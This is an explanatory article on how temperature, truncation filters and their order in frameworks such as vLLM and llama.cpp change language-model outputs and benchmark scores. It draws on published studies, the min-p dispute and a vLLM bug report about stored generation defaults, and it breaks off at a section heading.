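# How temperature and sampling settings change what a language model outputs, and how evaluations should report them

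## From a model's scores to the text a user sees

A large language model takes in text and computes a score for every token that could come next. Tokens are usually words or parts of words, and a model's vocabulary contains tens of thousands of them or more. Separate code, called the sampler, uses the scores to choose one token and adds it to the text. The model then scores the whole vocabulary again for the next position, and the process repeats until it meets a stopping condition. A 500-token answer therefore takes 500 rounds of scoring and sampling.

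The best-known sampler setting is temperature, which controls how often the sampler picks a token other than the top-scoring one. Other settings discard unlikely tokens, discourage repetition or limit length. These settings don't change the model's weights (the numbers fixed by training), but they can change the text a good deal, and so can change any test result based on that text. The sampler is usually part of an inference framework, software that loads a model and generates text with it, such as Transformers, vLLM, llama.cpp or Ollama. Each framework has its own default settings.

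### One pass through the sampler

The usual word for the model's raw scores is logits. A logit can be any number, positive or negative, and only the gaps between logits matter for what follows. The code of vLLM, an open-source framework, works through them in a fixed order. Leaving out some bookkeeping, one pass goes like this:

1. The model outputs one logit for each token in the vocabulary.
2. The sampler removes any tokens that the user has banned and adds any bonus or handicap that the user has attached to particular tokens.
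3. It applies penalties to tokens that have already appeared.
4. If the temperature is zero, it takes the token with the highest logit, and the pass ends here.
5. Otherwise it divides every logit by the temperature.
6. It discards unlikely tokens with one or more truncation filters.
7. It rescales the remaining probabilities so that they sum to one, and draws a token at random in proportion to them.

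Other frameworks arrange some of these steps differently; llama.cpp, for one, filters before it applies temperature unless told otherwise.

vLLM defines the three kinds of penalty used in step 3. A presence penalty applies to any token that has already occurred in the generated text, and a frequency penalty grows with the number of occurrences. A repetition penalty also takes into account tokens in the user's prompt. Hugging Face's *Utilities for Generation*, in the Transformers documentation, adds that the repetition penalty applies at most once per token and cites a suggested value of about 1.2. The usual implementation divides a positive logit by the penalty and multiplies a negative one by it. Because this happens before step 4, a penalty can change the output even at temperature zero. For example, if a token with a logit of 4 has already appeared and another with a logit of 3 has not,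 a repetition penalty of 1.4 lowers the first token's logit to 2.86, below that of the second.

The draw in step 7 uses random numbers, and the seed is the number that starts their generator. With the same seed, inputs, settings and a stable serving setup, a user can often reproduce an output, though Modular's *LLM inference parameters*, a vendor's handbook, warns against treating this as a guarantee. The loop ends when the sampler picks a special end-of-text token, when the text contains a stop string the user specified, or when the text reaches a maximum length. In vLLM's Python settings, that maximum defaults to 16 tokens, which is too short for most worked answers.

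### What temperature does to the probabilities

The function that converts logits into probabilities is the softmax. Write z_i for the logit of token i and T for the temperature. The probability of token i is then

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. As Grover (2025), in *Reliability Under Randomness*, sets out, T = 1 leaves the distribution as the model learned it, higher values flatten it, and values close to zero pile nearly all the probability onto the top token.

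To see the size of the effect, suppose a vocabulary has only five tokens, A to E, with logits 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0.

| Token | Logit | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0.865 | 0.636 | 0.429 |
| B | 3 | 0.117 | 0.234 | 0.260 |
| C | 2 | 0.016 | 0.086 | 0.158 |
| D | 1 | 0.002 | 0.032 | 0.096 |
| E | 0 | 0.0003 | 0.012 | 0.058 |

Temperature never changes the ranking of the tokens, but it does change the odds between any two of them, which equal exp((z_i − z_j) / T). A is 2.7 times as likely as B at T = 1, 7.4 times as likely at T = 0.5 and only 1.6 times as likely at T = 2. Temperature has a much stronger effect on tokens at the bottom of the table. Raising T from 0.5 to 2 halves the probability of A but multiplies that of E by 200.

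The idea of temperature is older than language models, and the standard reference is a 1985 paper by Ackley, Hinton and Sejnowski on Boltzmann machines, an early kind of neural network. *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (La Rosa, 2026) reports that vendors and frameworks now mostly set default temperatures between 0.6 and 1.0.

### Why temperature zero is a special case

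The formula is undefined at T = 0 because it divides by T. As T approaches zero, the probability of the highest-scoring token approaches one (if no other token ties with it) and every other probability approaches zero. Software therefore treats a temperature of zero as an instruction to skip the formula and choose the highest-scoring token, which is called greedy decoding.

vLLM treats any temperature below 0.00001 as greedy. It often processes greedy and random requests from several users together, dividing each request's scores by its temperature. For greedy requests, it divides by 1 instead, then ignores the random draw and returns the top token. Dividing by a very small temperature above zero can produce numbers too large for the computer to represent, so vLLM raises the user's setting to a safe minimum and logs a warning. At zero, it also switches off top-k, top-p and min-p, which would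 not change the output because they all keep the top token, but it still applies the penalties.

Greedy decoding removes the random draw, but a hosted model can still give different answers to the same prompt because small differences in arithmetic can change which token scores highest.

### The problem that truncation was meant to solve

Greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, works badly for long, open-ended text, at least with the models on which researchers first tried it. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) had GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model of that year, continue 5,000 web documents for up to 200 tokens each. Under greedy decoding, 73.66% of the continuations ended in a loop, with the same phrase at least three times in a row. Beam search, which tracks several candidate continuations at once and looks for the most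 probable whole, produced loops in 28.94% of cases, compared with 0.28% for human text. They also found that loops reinforce themselves, because each time a phrase repeats, the model gives a higher probability to its repeating again.

Drawing from the full distribution at T = 1 nearly eliminated the loops (0.22%) but produced text close to gibberish. One sample about stranded whales contained the word "umidauda", apparently a species of bird. Perplexity, which is higher for text that is less probable under the model, was 12.38 for human text and 22.73 for the sampled text. Holtzman and colleagues attributed the incoherence to what they called the unreliable tail, tens of thousands of tokens that each have a very low probability but together have too much. If 30,000 unsuitable tokens each have a probability of one in ten million, one of them will come up in 0.3% of draws, or about once every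 330 tokens.

Lowering the temperature makes the tail of unlikely tokens less probable but doesn't remove it, and it makes the text repetitive again. Truncation removes the tail without changing the relative probabilities of the remaining tokens.

### Top-k, top-p and min-p

Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens and discards the rest. Fan, Lewis and Dauphin (2018) popularized it in *Hierarchical Neural Story Generation*. They trained a model to write stories, using about 300,000 examples from a Reddit forum, and sampled each word from the 10 most likely candidates. Beam search had given them short, generic sentences, and unrestricted sampling let in very unlikely words. They pointed out that such mistakes don't appear in the training data, so the model isn't trained to continue after one.

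Holtzman and colleagues proposed top-p sampling, also known as nucleus sampling, which keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. They objected to top-k because no single k suits every position in a text. A small k makes the text bland where hundreds of words would fit, and a large k lets in bad candidates where only one or two would. Top-p keeps more tokens when the probability is spread across many of them and fewer when it is concentrated on a few.

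After either filter, the sampler divides each surviving probability by the sum of the survivors, so that they again total one. Here are both filters on the T = 1 column of the toy example:

| Token | No filter | Top-k, k = 2 | Top-p, p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.636 | 0.731 | 0.665 |
| B | 0.234 | 0.269 | 0.245 |
| C | 0.086 | 0 | 0.090 |
| D | 0.032 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 0.012 | 0 | 0 |

Top-k keeps A and B, whose probabilities sum to 0.870. Top-p also keeps C, because that sum is below 0.9, and the total rises to 0.957. A filter that deleted every token whose running total exceeds 0.9 would delete C and leave the set short of its target. OLMo-core's *Source code for olmo_core.generate.sampling*, from a toolkit for the open OLMo models, shifts its list of deletions down by one place to avoid this error.

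Min-p, the newest of the three filters, removes every token whose probability is below a threshold. *Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024) defines this threshold as the top token's probability multiplied by a base value, and recommends a base of 0.05 to 0.1. In the toy example, a base of 0.1 gives a threshold of 0.0636, so A, B and C remain, as they do under top-p.

The filters part ways once temperature changes. Top-k with k = 2 keeps A and B at every temperature, since temperature never alters the ranking. Top-p at 0.9 keeps two tokens at T = 0.5, three at T = 1 and four at T = 2. Min-p at 0.1 keeps two, three and all five. (These counts assume that the sampler applies temperature first.)

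Real distributions have a far longer tail than five tokens, and on them min-p can be much stricter than top-p. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a sentence that describes a rainbow as the refraction, reflection and dispersion of something. At T = 1 the model gives "light" a probability of 98.3% and "sunlight" 1.3%. At T = 3 "light" falls to 34.4%, and more than half of the probability lies outside those two words. Top-p still allows "water", "a" and "moisture", and raises "light" only to 38.2%. Min-p keeps only the two sensible words and raises "light" to 80.9%. The example somewhat overstates min-p's practical advantage, because few people run a model at T = 3.

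In the GPT-2 experiments, both top-p and top-k truncation could bring the perplexity of generated text close to the 12.38 of human text. Top-p at 0.95 reached 13.13, with loops in 0.36% of texts, and top-k at 640 reached 13.82, with loops in 0.28%. Top-k at 40, a common choice then, gave text that was too predictable, with a perplexity of 6.88. On a combined measure of human judgement and diversity, top-p at 0.95 scored 0.97 and top-k at 640 scored 0.94. The evidence for truncating at all was therefore much stronger than the evidence for preferring top-p to top-k with a well-chosen k. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and colleagues, 2023) later gave a theoretical reason for truncation, proving that discarding tokens below a probability threshold can guarantee that every sampled token has a nonzero probability in the language the model imitates.

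All of this concerns the quality of open-ended prose. The GPT-2 results do not settle whether filters help a current model answer more questions correctly at ordinary temperatures.

### Small chances over long outputs

Even a very small probability per token can become significant over a whole answer. If an event has probability q at each token, the chance that it never occurs in n tokens is (1 − q)^n. With q = 0.001 and n = 500, that is 0.999^500, or about 61%, so roughly four in ten answers will contain the event at least once. At 100 tokens, about 90% of answers do not contain it, and at 2,000 tokens, fewer than 14% do not.

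Temperature changes q, and the length of the answer magnifies the effect. In 100 successive draws from the toy distribution, the chance of drawing E at least once is about 3% at T = 0.5, 69% at T = 1 and 99.7% at T = 2.

The formula assumes that the chance is the same at every position and that one token doesn't affect the next, but neither is true of real text. At many positions the next token is nearly certain, while a few have many plausible next tokens. More importantly, the model has to continue from any odd token already in the text. Holtzman and colleagues explained the high perplexity of unfiltered sampling this way, arguing that unlikely tokens create a context from which it is hard to return to normal prose. A single unlikely token can therefore do more damage than the formula suggests, although a model can also recover from one.

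La Rosa ran three open models at rising temperatures on two tests: GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and MMLU-Pro, a set of ten-option multiple-choice questions. The median answer was 212 tokens on GSM8K and 398 on MMLU-Pro. Each model's accuracy fell by half at a lower temperature on MMLU-Pro than on GSM8K. This gives some support to the idea that the effect of temperature accumulates over an answer, but the tests also differ in subject and format, so length may not be the whole explanation.

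### Scoring fixed answers and grading generated text

Some evaluations don't use the sampler. In one common design, the evaluator supplies the possible answers and looks up the probability the model assigns to each. If an answer has several tokens, the evaluator adds the logarithms of their probabilities. The answer with the highest total counts as the model's choice. Temperature, filters and seed have no effect because nothing is sampled.

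In the other design, the model writes an answer and a person or program grades the text, so every setting matters. Suppose that A to E in the toy example are the options of a multiple-choice question and A is correct. Probability scoring counts the model as correct at any temperature. With the same logits, the model's written answer is correct 63.6% of the time at T = 1 and 42.9% of the time at T = 2.

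Fan and colleagues used both designs in one paper. On fixed text, they computed perplexity on human-written test stories and measured how often a story was more probable under its true prompt than under any of nine random ones. They also showed human judges stories that the models had written, and those stories depended on the choice of k = 10 and on a temperature tuned separately for each model.

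Grading text also requires a parser, software that finds the answer in the output. La Rosa's parser looks for a set final sentence and, if that is missing, falls back on the last number or the last letter in parentheses. Grover's took the first whole number in the output. An answer that shows its working could pass under one rule and fail under the other. The parser also affects how incoherent text is scored. Such text usually contains a number somewhere, so La Rosa's fallback recorded it as a wrong answer on GSM8K, while on MMLU-Pro it mostly counted as no answer. La Rosa also cut answers off at 512 tokens on GSM8K and 1,024 on MMLU-Pro, and some models hit the limit in the middle of sound reasoning.

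When an evaluation scores a model by its probabilities, the framework may report them from before or after the sampler has altered them. vLLM now computes them from the original logits by default. Its previous sampler used the logits after penalties and temperature, so the same request could return different numbers from the two versions. Hugging Face's Transformers library offers both sets, labeling the unprocessed values "logits" and the processed ones "scores". An evaluator who wants the model's own probabilities needs the unprocessed values.

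## Filtering before or after temperature: llama.cpp and thirteen open models

Frameworks differ in whether they apply temperature before or after a truncation filter such as top-p. vLLM divides the logits by the temperature and then filters the result. llama.cpp, which many people use to run open models on their own computers, filters the original distribution and then applies temperature to the remaining tokens. The same temperature and top-p settings can therefore produce different sets of candidate tokens in the two frameworks.

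The guide *Sampling args in llama-server* lists llama.cpp's default sequence as the penalties, then six filters, then temperature. According to La Rosa, three of the filters are active by default: top-k at 40, top-p at 0.95 and min-p at 0.05. Someone who sets only a temperature in llama.cpp is therefore also using these three filters. Min-p has been on by default, at 0.05, since the developers of llama.cpp added it.

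*Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (Roush, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Transformers and SGLang, another framework for serving models, apply temperature before filtering, as vLLM does. For Transformers, the earlier min-p paper by Nguyen and colleagues puts filtering after temperature in its description of the code but before temperature in an appendix. The appendix is probably wrong, since three of the min-p paper's authors also co-wrote the 2026 paper, which contradicts it.

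The order of the filters relative to each other can matter too, as Mistral AI's documentation page *Concept Deep Dive* points out. In the toy distribution at T = 1, top-p at 0.9 followed by top-k at 3 keeps A, B and C. If top-k goes first, it leaves the same three tokens with rescaled probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Top-p then keeps only A and B, because their probabilities add up to 0.910.

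### The five-token example in both orders

In the earlier example, where the tokens have logits 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, the order changes which tokens are kept at T = 2 and top-p = 0.9. If temperature comes first, it flattens the distribution so that A, B and C add up to only 0.85, and the filter also keeps D. If the filter comes first, it uses the T = 1 distribution, where A, B and C add up to 0.96, so it keeps only those three. Temperature then flattens their probabilities.

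| Token | T = 2, no filter | Top-p 0.9, temperature first | Top-p 0.9, truncation first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.429 | 0.455 | 0.506 |
| B | 0.260 | 0.276 | 0.307 |
| C | 0.158 | 0.167 | 0.186 |
| D | 0.096 | 0.102 | 0 |
| E | 0.058 | 0 | 0 |

With temperature first, the sampler draws D 10.2% of the time. With truncation first, it never draws D.

Min-p at 0.05 gives a wider split: temperature first keeps all five tokens, and truncation first keeps three. A little algebra shows why. Write b for min-p's base value and z_max for the highest logit. In terms of logits, min-p keeps token i when

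z_max − z_i ≤ T × ln(1/b)

For b = 0.05, ln(1/b) is just under 3. At T = 1, this is how far a token's logit can be below the top logit before the filter removes it, so D, which is exactly 3 below, is removed. At T = 2 the limit doubles to almost 6, and the filter keeps both D and E. If truncation comes before temperature, the limit stays at its T = 1 value at every temperature.

Below T = 1 the effect reverses. At T = 0.5 with top-p at 0.9, applying temperature first keeps only A and B, while truncating first also keeps C. The order matters much less here, because the low temperature makes C rare anyway (1.6% of draws). At T = 1 both orders give the same result, since dividing the logits by 1 leaves them unchanged.

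Roush and colleagues applied temperature before filtering and counted the tokens left at each step while ten models wrote long stories. Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 increased the median from 2 tokens to about 90,000 with top-p at 0.9, and from 1 to 14 with min-p at 0.1.

### Why the order does not affect top-k or top-nσ

Top-k keeps the same k tokens in either order, because temperature never changes the ranking.

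Top-nσ ("top n sigma") is a newer filter that works on logits instead of probabilities. It keeps token i if

z_i ≥ z_max − n × σ

where σ is the standard deviation of all the logits and n is usually 1. Dividing every logit by T divides the gap to the top and the standard deviation by the same amount, so the same tokens pass. In the toy example, σ is 1.41 and the cutoff is 2.59, which A and B clear. At T = 2 the logits are 2, 1.5, 1, 0.5 and 0, the cutoff is 1.29, and again only A and B clear it. *Min-k Sampling* (2026) describes another rule of this kind. It sorts the logits and looks for the largest drop from one to the next, relative to the whole range and weighted toward the top of the list. Temperature doesn't move the position of that drop.

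A set of tokens that stays the same at every temperature can still include bad choices. Top-k at 50 keeps about 50 tokens even where only one makes sense, and a high temperature gives the other 49 a real chance of being sampled. Roush and colleagues tested samplers by running the model Qwen3.5-9B as a coding agent, where one stray character can make a command unusable. The agent worked on 100 software issues from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports. At T = 1, all the samplers tested resolved between 33 and 37 issues. At T = 2, top-k resolved none and top-nσ resolved 51.

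Top-nσ achieves this partly by often leaving only one candidate, in which case temperature has no effect. In the story-writing runs at T = 1, it left one candidate on 52% of steps.

### Thirteen models at three temperatures

The effect of the filters and their order depends on how a model behaves at a given temperature without them. La Rosa measured this for thirteen instruction-tuned open models at T = 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3, using the first 50 questions of GSM8K and the first 50 of MMLU-Pro. With sampling on, each model answered every question three times per configuration. The runs produced 232,700 graded answers in total.

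Seven of the models, from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma families, ran with eight decoding configurations: greedy decoding, temperature sampling with no filter, four filters applied after temperature (top-p at 0.95, top-k at 40, min-p at 0.05 and top-nσ at 1), and the same top-p and min-p filters applied before temperature. Each also ran at four levels of quantization, which stores the weights at lower precision to save memory. The other six models started with only greedy decoding and unfiltered sampling. Three of them lost enough accuracy to meet a criterion set in advance, so they ran with all eight configurations.

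Under plain sampling, six of the thirteen models lost between 17 and 38 percentage points on MMLU-Pro as the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3:

| Model | T = 0.7 | T = 1.0 | T = 1.3 | Points lost, 0.7 to 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 38.0% | 10.0% | 38.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 40.0% | 33.3% | 3.3% | 36.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 61.3% | 59.3% | 32.7% | 28.7 |
| Hermes-3-8B | 46.7% | 36.0% | 27.3% | 19.3 |
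| OLMo-3-7B | 39.3% | 40.7% | 22.0% | 17.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 44.0% | 42.7% | 27.3% | 16.7 |

La Rosa calls these six fragile and the other seven robust. The robust models lost at most 10 points, and Qwen3-4B lost none. On GSM8K, where answers are about half as long, only Llama-3.1-8B (30 points) and Llama-3.2-3B (38 points) lost heavily.

Random guessing on a ten-option test scores 10%, so a score of 3.3% means the model had mostly stopped giving answers. La Rosa sorted the MMLU-Pro responses into correct answers, wrong answers, and responses that hit the length limit or contained nothing the parser could grade. Between temperatures of 0.7 and 1.3, the third group grew by 26 to 78 percentage points in the fragile models, while the share of wrong answers fell or stayed flat. One Llama-3.1-8B response began with a sensible plan for valuing an inventory and ended in a string of unrelated words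 and word fragments.

Some answers that hit the limit are coherent, so La Rosa had Claude Fable 5.1 label 152 answers without showing it which model or temperature had produced them. The sample included eight Llama-3.1-8B answers that hit the limit at 1.3, all of them gibberish, and eight that hit it at 0.7, all of them coherent reasoning that was cut off. Llama-3.1-8B could still reason at 1.3 when its output stayed coherent. It finished only 19 of 150 answers in the requested form, but 78.9% of those were correct, the same as with greedy decoding on those questions.

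This pattern fits the idea that small errors build up over an answer, but that idea doesn't explain why some models are much more vulnerable than others. Post-training is part of the reason. Hermes-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B start from the same base model, but Hermes-3-8B lost half as much. La Rosa did not identify which part of post-training makes the difference.

The robust models also lose accuracy, but at higher temperatures. In La Rosa's runs up to T = 2.0, Qwen2.5-7B lost 4 points on GSM8K at 1.3, 24 at 1.5 and 70 at 1.7. Gemma-3-12B declined at slightly higher temperatures, losing 43 points at 1.7 and 84 at 2.0. The labels "fragile" and "robust" therefore describe where a model's accuracy starts to drop sharply relative to T = 1.3, which is somewhat above the usual defaults.

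### What the filters recover, and what the order changes

The filters made no clear difference on models that kept their accuracy. La Rosa compared each filter with plain sampling on six such models, at temperatures 0.7 and 1.0, on both tests. The largest gain in 96 comparisons was 3.3 points. Each test had only 50 questions, so the filters could still have a modest benefit, and the 95% upper bound on the largest true gain was 9 points.

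Llama-3.1-8B at 1.3 looked completely different. These scores combine all four quantization levels, so plain sampling on MMLU-Pro comes out at 7.0% instead of the 10.0% above:

| Llama-3.1-8B at T = 1.3 | GSM8K | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 44.2% | 7.0% |
| Top-p 0.95, temperature first | 63.8% | 16.0% |
| Top-p 0.95, truncation first | 73.0% | 37.5% |
| Top-k 40 | 58.7% | 26.8% |
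| Min-p 0.05, temperature first | 72.0% | 39.5% |
| Min-p 0.05, truncation first | 76.2% | 43.5% |
| Top-nσ 1 | 80.8% | 48.8% |
| Greedy decoding, for comparison | 78.0% | 54.0% |

Every filter helped, and the order of top-p and temperature changed the MMLU-Pro score by more than 20 points. An evaluation report that gave only "temperature 1.3, top-p 0.95" would fit both a score of 16.0% and a score of 37.5%. Both scores came from llama.cpp, and each request set the order explicitly, so nothing else about the framework can explain the gap. Min-p gained only 4 points from truncating first, as expected, because its candidate set grows more slowly with temperature.

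The order hardly mattered at lower temperatures. In La Rosa's results for the seven main-grid models, reversing it changed accuracy by at most 3.7 points at temperatures 0.7 and 1.0. That largest gap, for min-p with Mistral-7B on GSM8K, was at 1.0, where the two orders are mathematically the same and any difference must be chance. No gap at 0.7 exceeded 3 points.

The one apparent exception is outside the main grid. Hermes-3-8B at temperature 0.7 scored 54.7% on MMLU-Pro with top-p before temperature and 41.3% with top-p after it. This gap is probably luck as well. At 0.7, applying top-p first keeps more tokens than applying it last and fewer than plain sampling, so the score should fall between 41.3% and the 42.7% from plain sampling.

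Roush and colleagues tested both orders at higher temperatures and on longer texts. They had four models write 8,000 tokens of fiction and had another model, gpt-oss-120b, rate passages from 1 to 10. At T = 1, min-p at 0.1 scored 4.6. At T = 2, it scored 2.6 with temperature first and 4.6 with truncation first. Top-p at 0.9 scored 4.7 at T = 1, but at T = 2 it scored 1.0 with temperature first and 2.7 with truncation first, so truncating first prevented only part of the drop. They explain that when the model is unsure, top-p keeps many poor candidates even at T = 1, and a high temperature then makes those candidates more likely. Top-k scored 1.4 at T = 2 in both orders, as expected, because temperature doesn't change how tokens rank.

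A model's ratings of fiction are weak evidence on their own, but truncating first also did better on tests with fixed scoring rules. On LongProc, a set of tasks with long structured outputs such as tables and travel plans, min-p at 0.1 scored 15% at T = 2 with temperature first and 25% with truncation first.

### The check with a second framework, and the study's limits

La Rosa's main results all came from llama.cpp running quantized models, so that software or the model conversion could have caused the collapse. The choice of framework can change scores even under greedy decoding. La Rosa reran three models through Transformers, using the official weights or a mirror of them. Llama-3.2-3B at full 16-bit precision lost 40 points on GSM8K and 36 on MMLU-Pro, compared with 38 and 37 in llama.cpp. Llama-3.1-8B, stored at 8 bits to fit on the graphics card, lost 43 points on each. Qwen3-4B kept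 its accuracy, as it had in llama.cpp. The margins of error on these comparisons are about 20 points wide, so the reruns show that the collapse happens in both frameworks, but not whether it is equally severe.

The small number of questions is the study's main weakness. La Rosa ran Hermes-3-8B twice on MMLU-Pro at T = 1.0 with plain sampling and got 36.0% and 42.7%. A difference of five points between two settings on one model therefore means little, but a drop of 38 points is far larger than the gap between those two runs. The first 50 questions of MMLU-Pro are also all about business, because the test is sorted by subject. When La Rosa drew 50 others from all 14 subjects, Llama-3.1-8B lost 43 points, Qwen2.5-7B lost 6 and Gemma-3-12B lost 7, so the contrast between the models doesn't depend on the subject.

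The models were small by current standards, with 1.7 to 12 billion parameters, and ran with thinking mode off, so they did not write out long reasoning before answering. A brief trial on 25 questions suggests that thinking mode matters. With it on, Qwen3-8B, one of the robust models, lost 10 points on MMLU-Pro when the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3, compared with fewer than 3 with it off. La Rosa also tried each filter at only one strength and did not test open-ended tasks, which the filters were designed for.

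An evaluator can look for fragility without knowing the right answers. In La Rosa's runs, fragile models could be distinguished from robust ones by either a rise in the share of answers that hit the length limit or a fall in the share that ended in the requested form as temperature increased from 0.7 to 1.3.

### The dispute over min-p

La Rosa's results bear on an argument about whether min-p is better than older filters. The accuracy case for it came from Nguyen and colleagues, who ran the model Mistral 7B on GSM8K and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. These are their scores in percent, with temperature first:

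| Test and sampler | T = 0.7 | T = 1.0 | T = 1.5 | T = 2.0 | T = 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, plain sampling | 29.6 | 17.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GSM8K, top-p | 36.1 | 27.7 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GSM8K, min-p | 35.2 | 30.9 | 18.4 | 6.2 | 0.0 |
| GPQA, plain sampling | 27.2 | 22.8 | 25.2 | 5.8 | 0.9 |
| GPQA, top-p | 29.0 | 25.0 | 24.8 | 6.5 | 0.5 |
| GPQA, min-p | 29.2 | 25.9 | 28.1 | 26.3 | 24.6 |

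The GSM8K results at 1.5 and 2.0 are a real advantage over top-p, though greedy decoding scored 39.4%, more than twice what min-p managed at 1.5. The GPQA results show less than they seem to. Random guessing scores 25%, so min-p at high temperatures kept the model producing readable answers that were about as good as guesses. Llama 3.1 8B, a stronger model, gives a clearer picture. On GSM8K at T = 1.5 it scored 10.4% with plain sampling, 48.4% with top-p at 0.9 and 67.3% with min-p at 0.05. (For min-p at 0.1, the paper prints the same three GSM8K scores at T = 1.5, 2 and 3 for this model as for the much smaller Llama 3.2 3B, which looks like a copying error.)

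*Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch, 2025) challenged these claims. One objection was that a method looks better if researchers try more settings for it and report the best result. In one of the original experiments, where a language model judged creative writing, min-p was tried with about twice as many settings as top-p and ten times as many as plain sampling.

They therefore ran GSM8K again with nine models, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version, at 31 temperatures from 0 to 3. They tested top-k, top-p and min-p at six strengths each. They then drew the same number of random settings for each sampler, from 1 to 100, recorded each sampler's best score, and averaged over 150 repetitions. Min-p was largely indistinguishable from the others. They repeated the test with another prompt format after Nguyen and colleagues objected to the first, and min-p came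 out ahead on 2 of 12 models.

Nguyen and colleagues fixed the temperature and asked which filter did best there, arguing that users choose a temperature and stay with it. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared samplers at each one's best temperature and strength. On a test with one right answer, the best temperature is usually low, and low temperatures leave little for any filter to remove. Schaeffer and colleagues' comparison could therefore show a tie even if min-p were far better at T = 2. They accept that min-p may sometimes help at high temperatures, but point out that every sampler does worse there than at ordinary ones.

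La Rosa's results agree with what both sides measured. Filters raise accuracy at high temperatures by recovering accuracy lost to the temperature increase, and they have no measurable effect when there was no loss. This may also explain why min-p beats plain sampling by 13 points on GSM8K in the original table, even at the ordinary temperature of 1.0. In that experiment, Mistral 7B had already lost 12 points between temperatures 0.7 and 1.0. In La Rosa's experiment, which used a different prompt, it lost fewer than 3 points, and min-p gave no gain.

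Roush and colleagues, three of whom wrote the original min-p paper, have since moved toward this view. They report that most samplers perform about the same at T = 1. In their tests, min-p also did much worse than top-nσ at T = 2, resolving 16 of 100 software issues while top-nσ resolved 51. They found some differences at T = 1 on harder tasks. On LongBench v2, which asks questions about very long documents, min-p scored 39.2% and top-p 36.6%, a statistically significant gap. La Rosa's results on short questions can't rule out an advantage of that size.

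The evidence from human readers is weaker. Nguyen and colleagues had 54 people rate stories for quality and diversity, and concluded that min-p consistently beat top-p. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the paper had left out the ratings for plain sampling, a third of the data. They compared min-p with top-p and plain sampling in twelve tests, and only one difference remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests. Nguyen and colleagues then ran a second study with vLLM instead of Transformers, arguing that Transformers had hidden min-p's benefit in the first study by applying temperature after filtering. The second study also changed the participants, filter strengths, stories and rating instructions, so it can't isolate the effect of the order. If Transformers does apply temperature first, as a later paper by Nguyen and colleagues says, the order was the same in both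 studies.

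## vLLM's switch to the settings stored with each model

For sampling settings that the user left out, vLLM used to supply neutral values (a temperature of 1, a top-p of 1, and no top-k or min-p), which leave the model's distribution unchanged. Since version 0.8.0, released in March 2025, it has first used the values in generation_config.json, a file that many developers publish in the same repository as an open model's weights. The file can set a temperature, truncation filters, a repetition penalty and a maximum output length. Upgrading vLLM can therefore change the values used by an evaluation script that leaves some of these settings out, even if nobody edits the script.

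vLLM could read the file before then, but only if the user asked for it. vLLM's *Offline Inference With Default Generation Config*, an example script for version 0.6.6, turns the feature on by setting an option to "auto". According to a comment in the script, the developers left it off by default to keep vLLM's behavior the same as in earlier versions. The release notes for vLLM 0.8.0 list the new default under breaking changes.

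The same release made two other changes that can affect outputs. It removed the default seed, so users who wanted repeatable samples had to set one (the current server documentation lists a default of 0). It also made a rewritten engine, V1, the default. If scores changed after the upgrade, the switch to each model's stored settings, the seed change or the new engine could have contributed.

### A temperature of 10 with no effect

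The user SorenNumind (2025), in *[Bug]: Temperature is ignored in vLLM 0.8.0/0.8.1*, ran into the change on March 20 after sending a string of ten random letters and digits to Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, an image-and-text model, at a temperature of 10. In vLLM 0.7 and earlier, the model returned random tokens until it hit the length limit, as expected. In 0.8.0 and 0.8.1, it replied that the string didn't appear to be a meaningful word or question, the same reply it gave at temperature zero.

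vLLM's developers took a day to find the cause. One of them could not reproduce the problem with a Llama model or with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a text-only relative. Another, Roger Wang, wondered about the V1 engine, then ran Qwen2.5-VL offline, from a Python script with no server. There, temperature worked. At zero, the model continued "Hello, my name is" with the same words about a 15-year-old boy four times out of four, and at 10 it produced fragments of code and of half a dozen languages.

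Wang then found that the model's repository stored top-p = 0.001 and top-k = 1. The server now applied both values to any request that didn't set them, and SorenNumind's request had set only the temperature.

Top-k = 1 leaves one candidate, the token with the highest logit. If z is that logit, the softmax over the remaining candidates has a single term, and

p = exp(z / T) / exp(z / T) = 1

for every T above zero. The surviving token is the same one at every temperature, so the model in effect runs with greedy decoding. In the five-token example, T = 10 gives A to E probabilities of 0.242, 0.219, 0.198, 0.179 and 0.162. Top-k = 1 then removes B to E and raises A to 1.

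Top-p at 0.001 usually leaves a single candidate token too, but not always, because vLLM applies temperature before the filter. The top token must still have a probability of at least 0.001 after temperature is applied. If all the tokens in a 150,000-token vocabulary were equally likely, each would have a probability of about 0.0000067, and top-p at 0.001 would keep 150 of them. At a temperature of 10, top-k was therefore probably the setting that left only one candidate.

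Restarting the server with `--generation-config vllm` fixed the problem by stopping vLLM from loading the file, which brings back the neutral defaults. SorenNumind confirmed that it worked, and the developers closed the report as a changed default, not a bug. Wang, in *[Misc][Doc] Add note regarding loading generation_config by default*, then added notes to the documentation and a warning that vLLM logs when a model's file overrides its defaults. As first written, the warning gave the option that turns the feature off but did not list the stored values. Someone sending requests from another machine may also never see the warning, because it goes to the vLLM process's log.

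SorenNumind noticed the problem because text sampled at a temperature of 10 should be gibberish. At 0.7, sampled and greedy answers can both read normally, so a user would have to ask the same question several times to notice that the answers never varied.

### Which value takes effect

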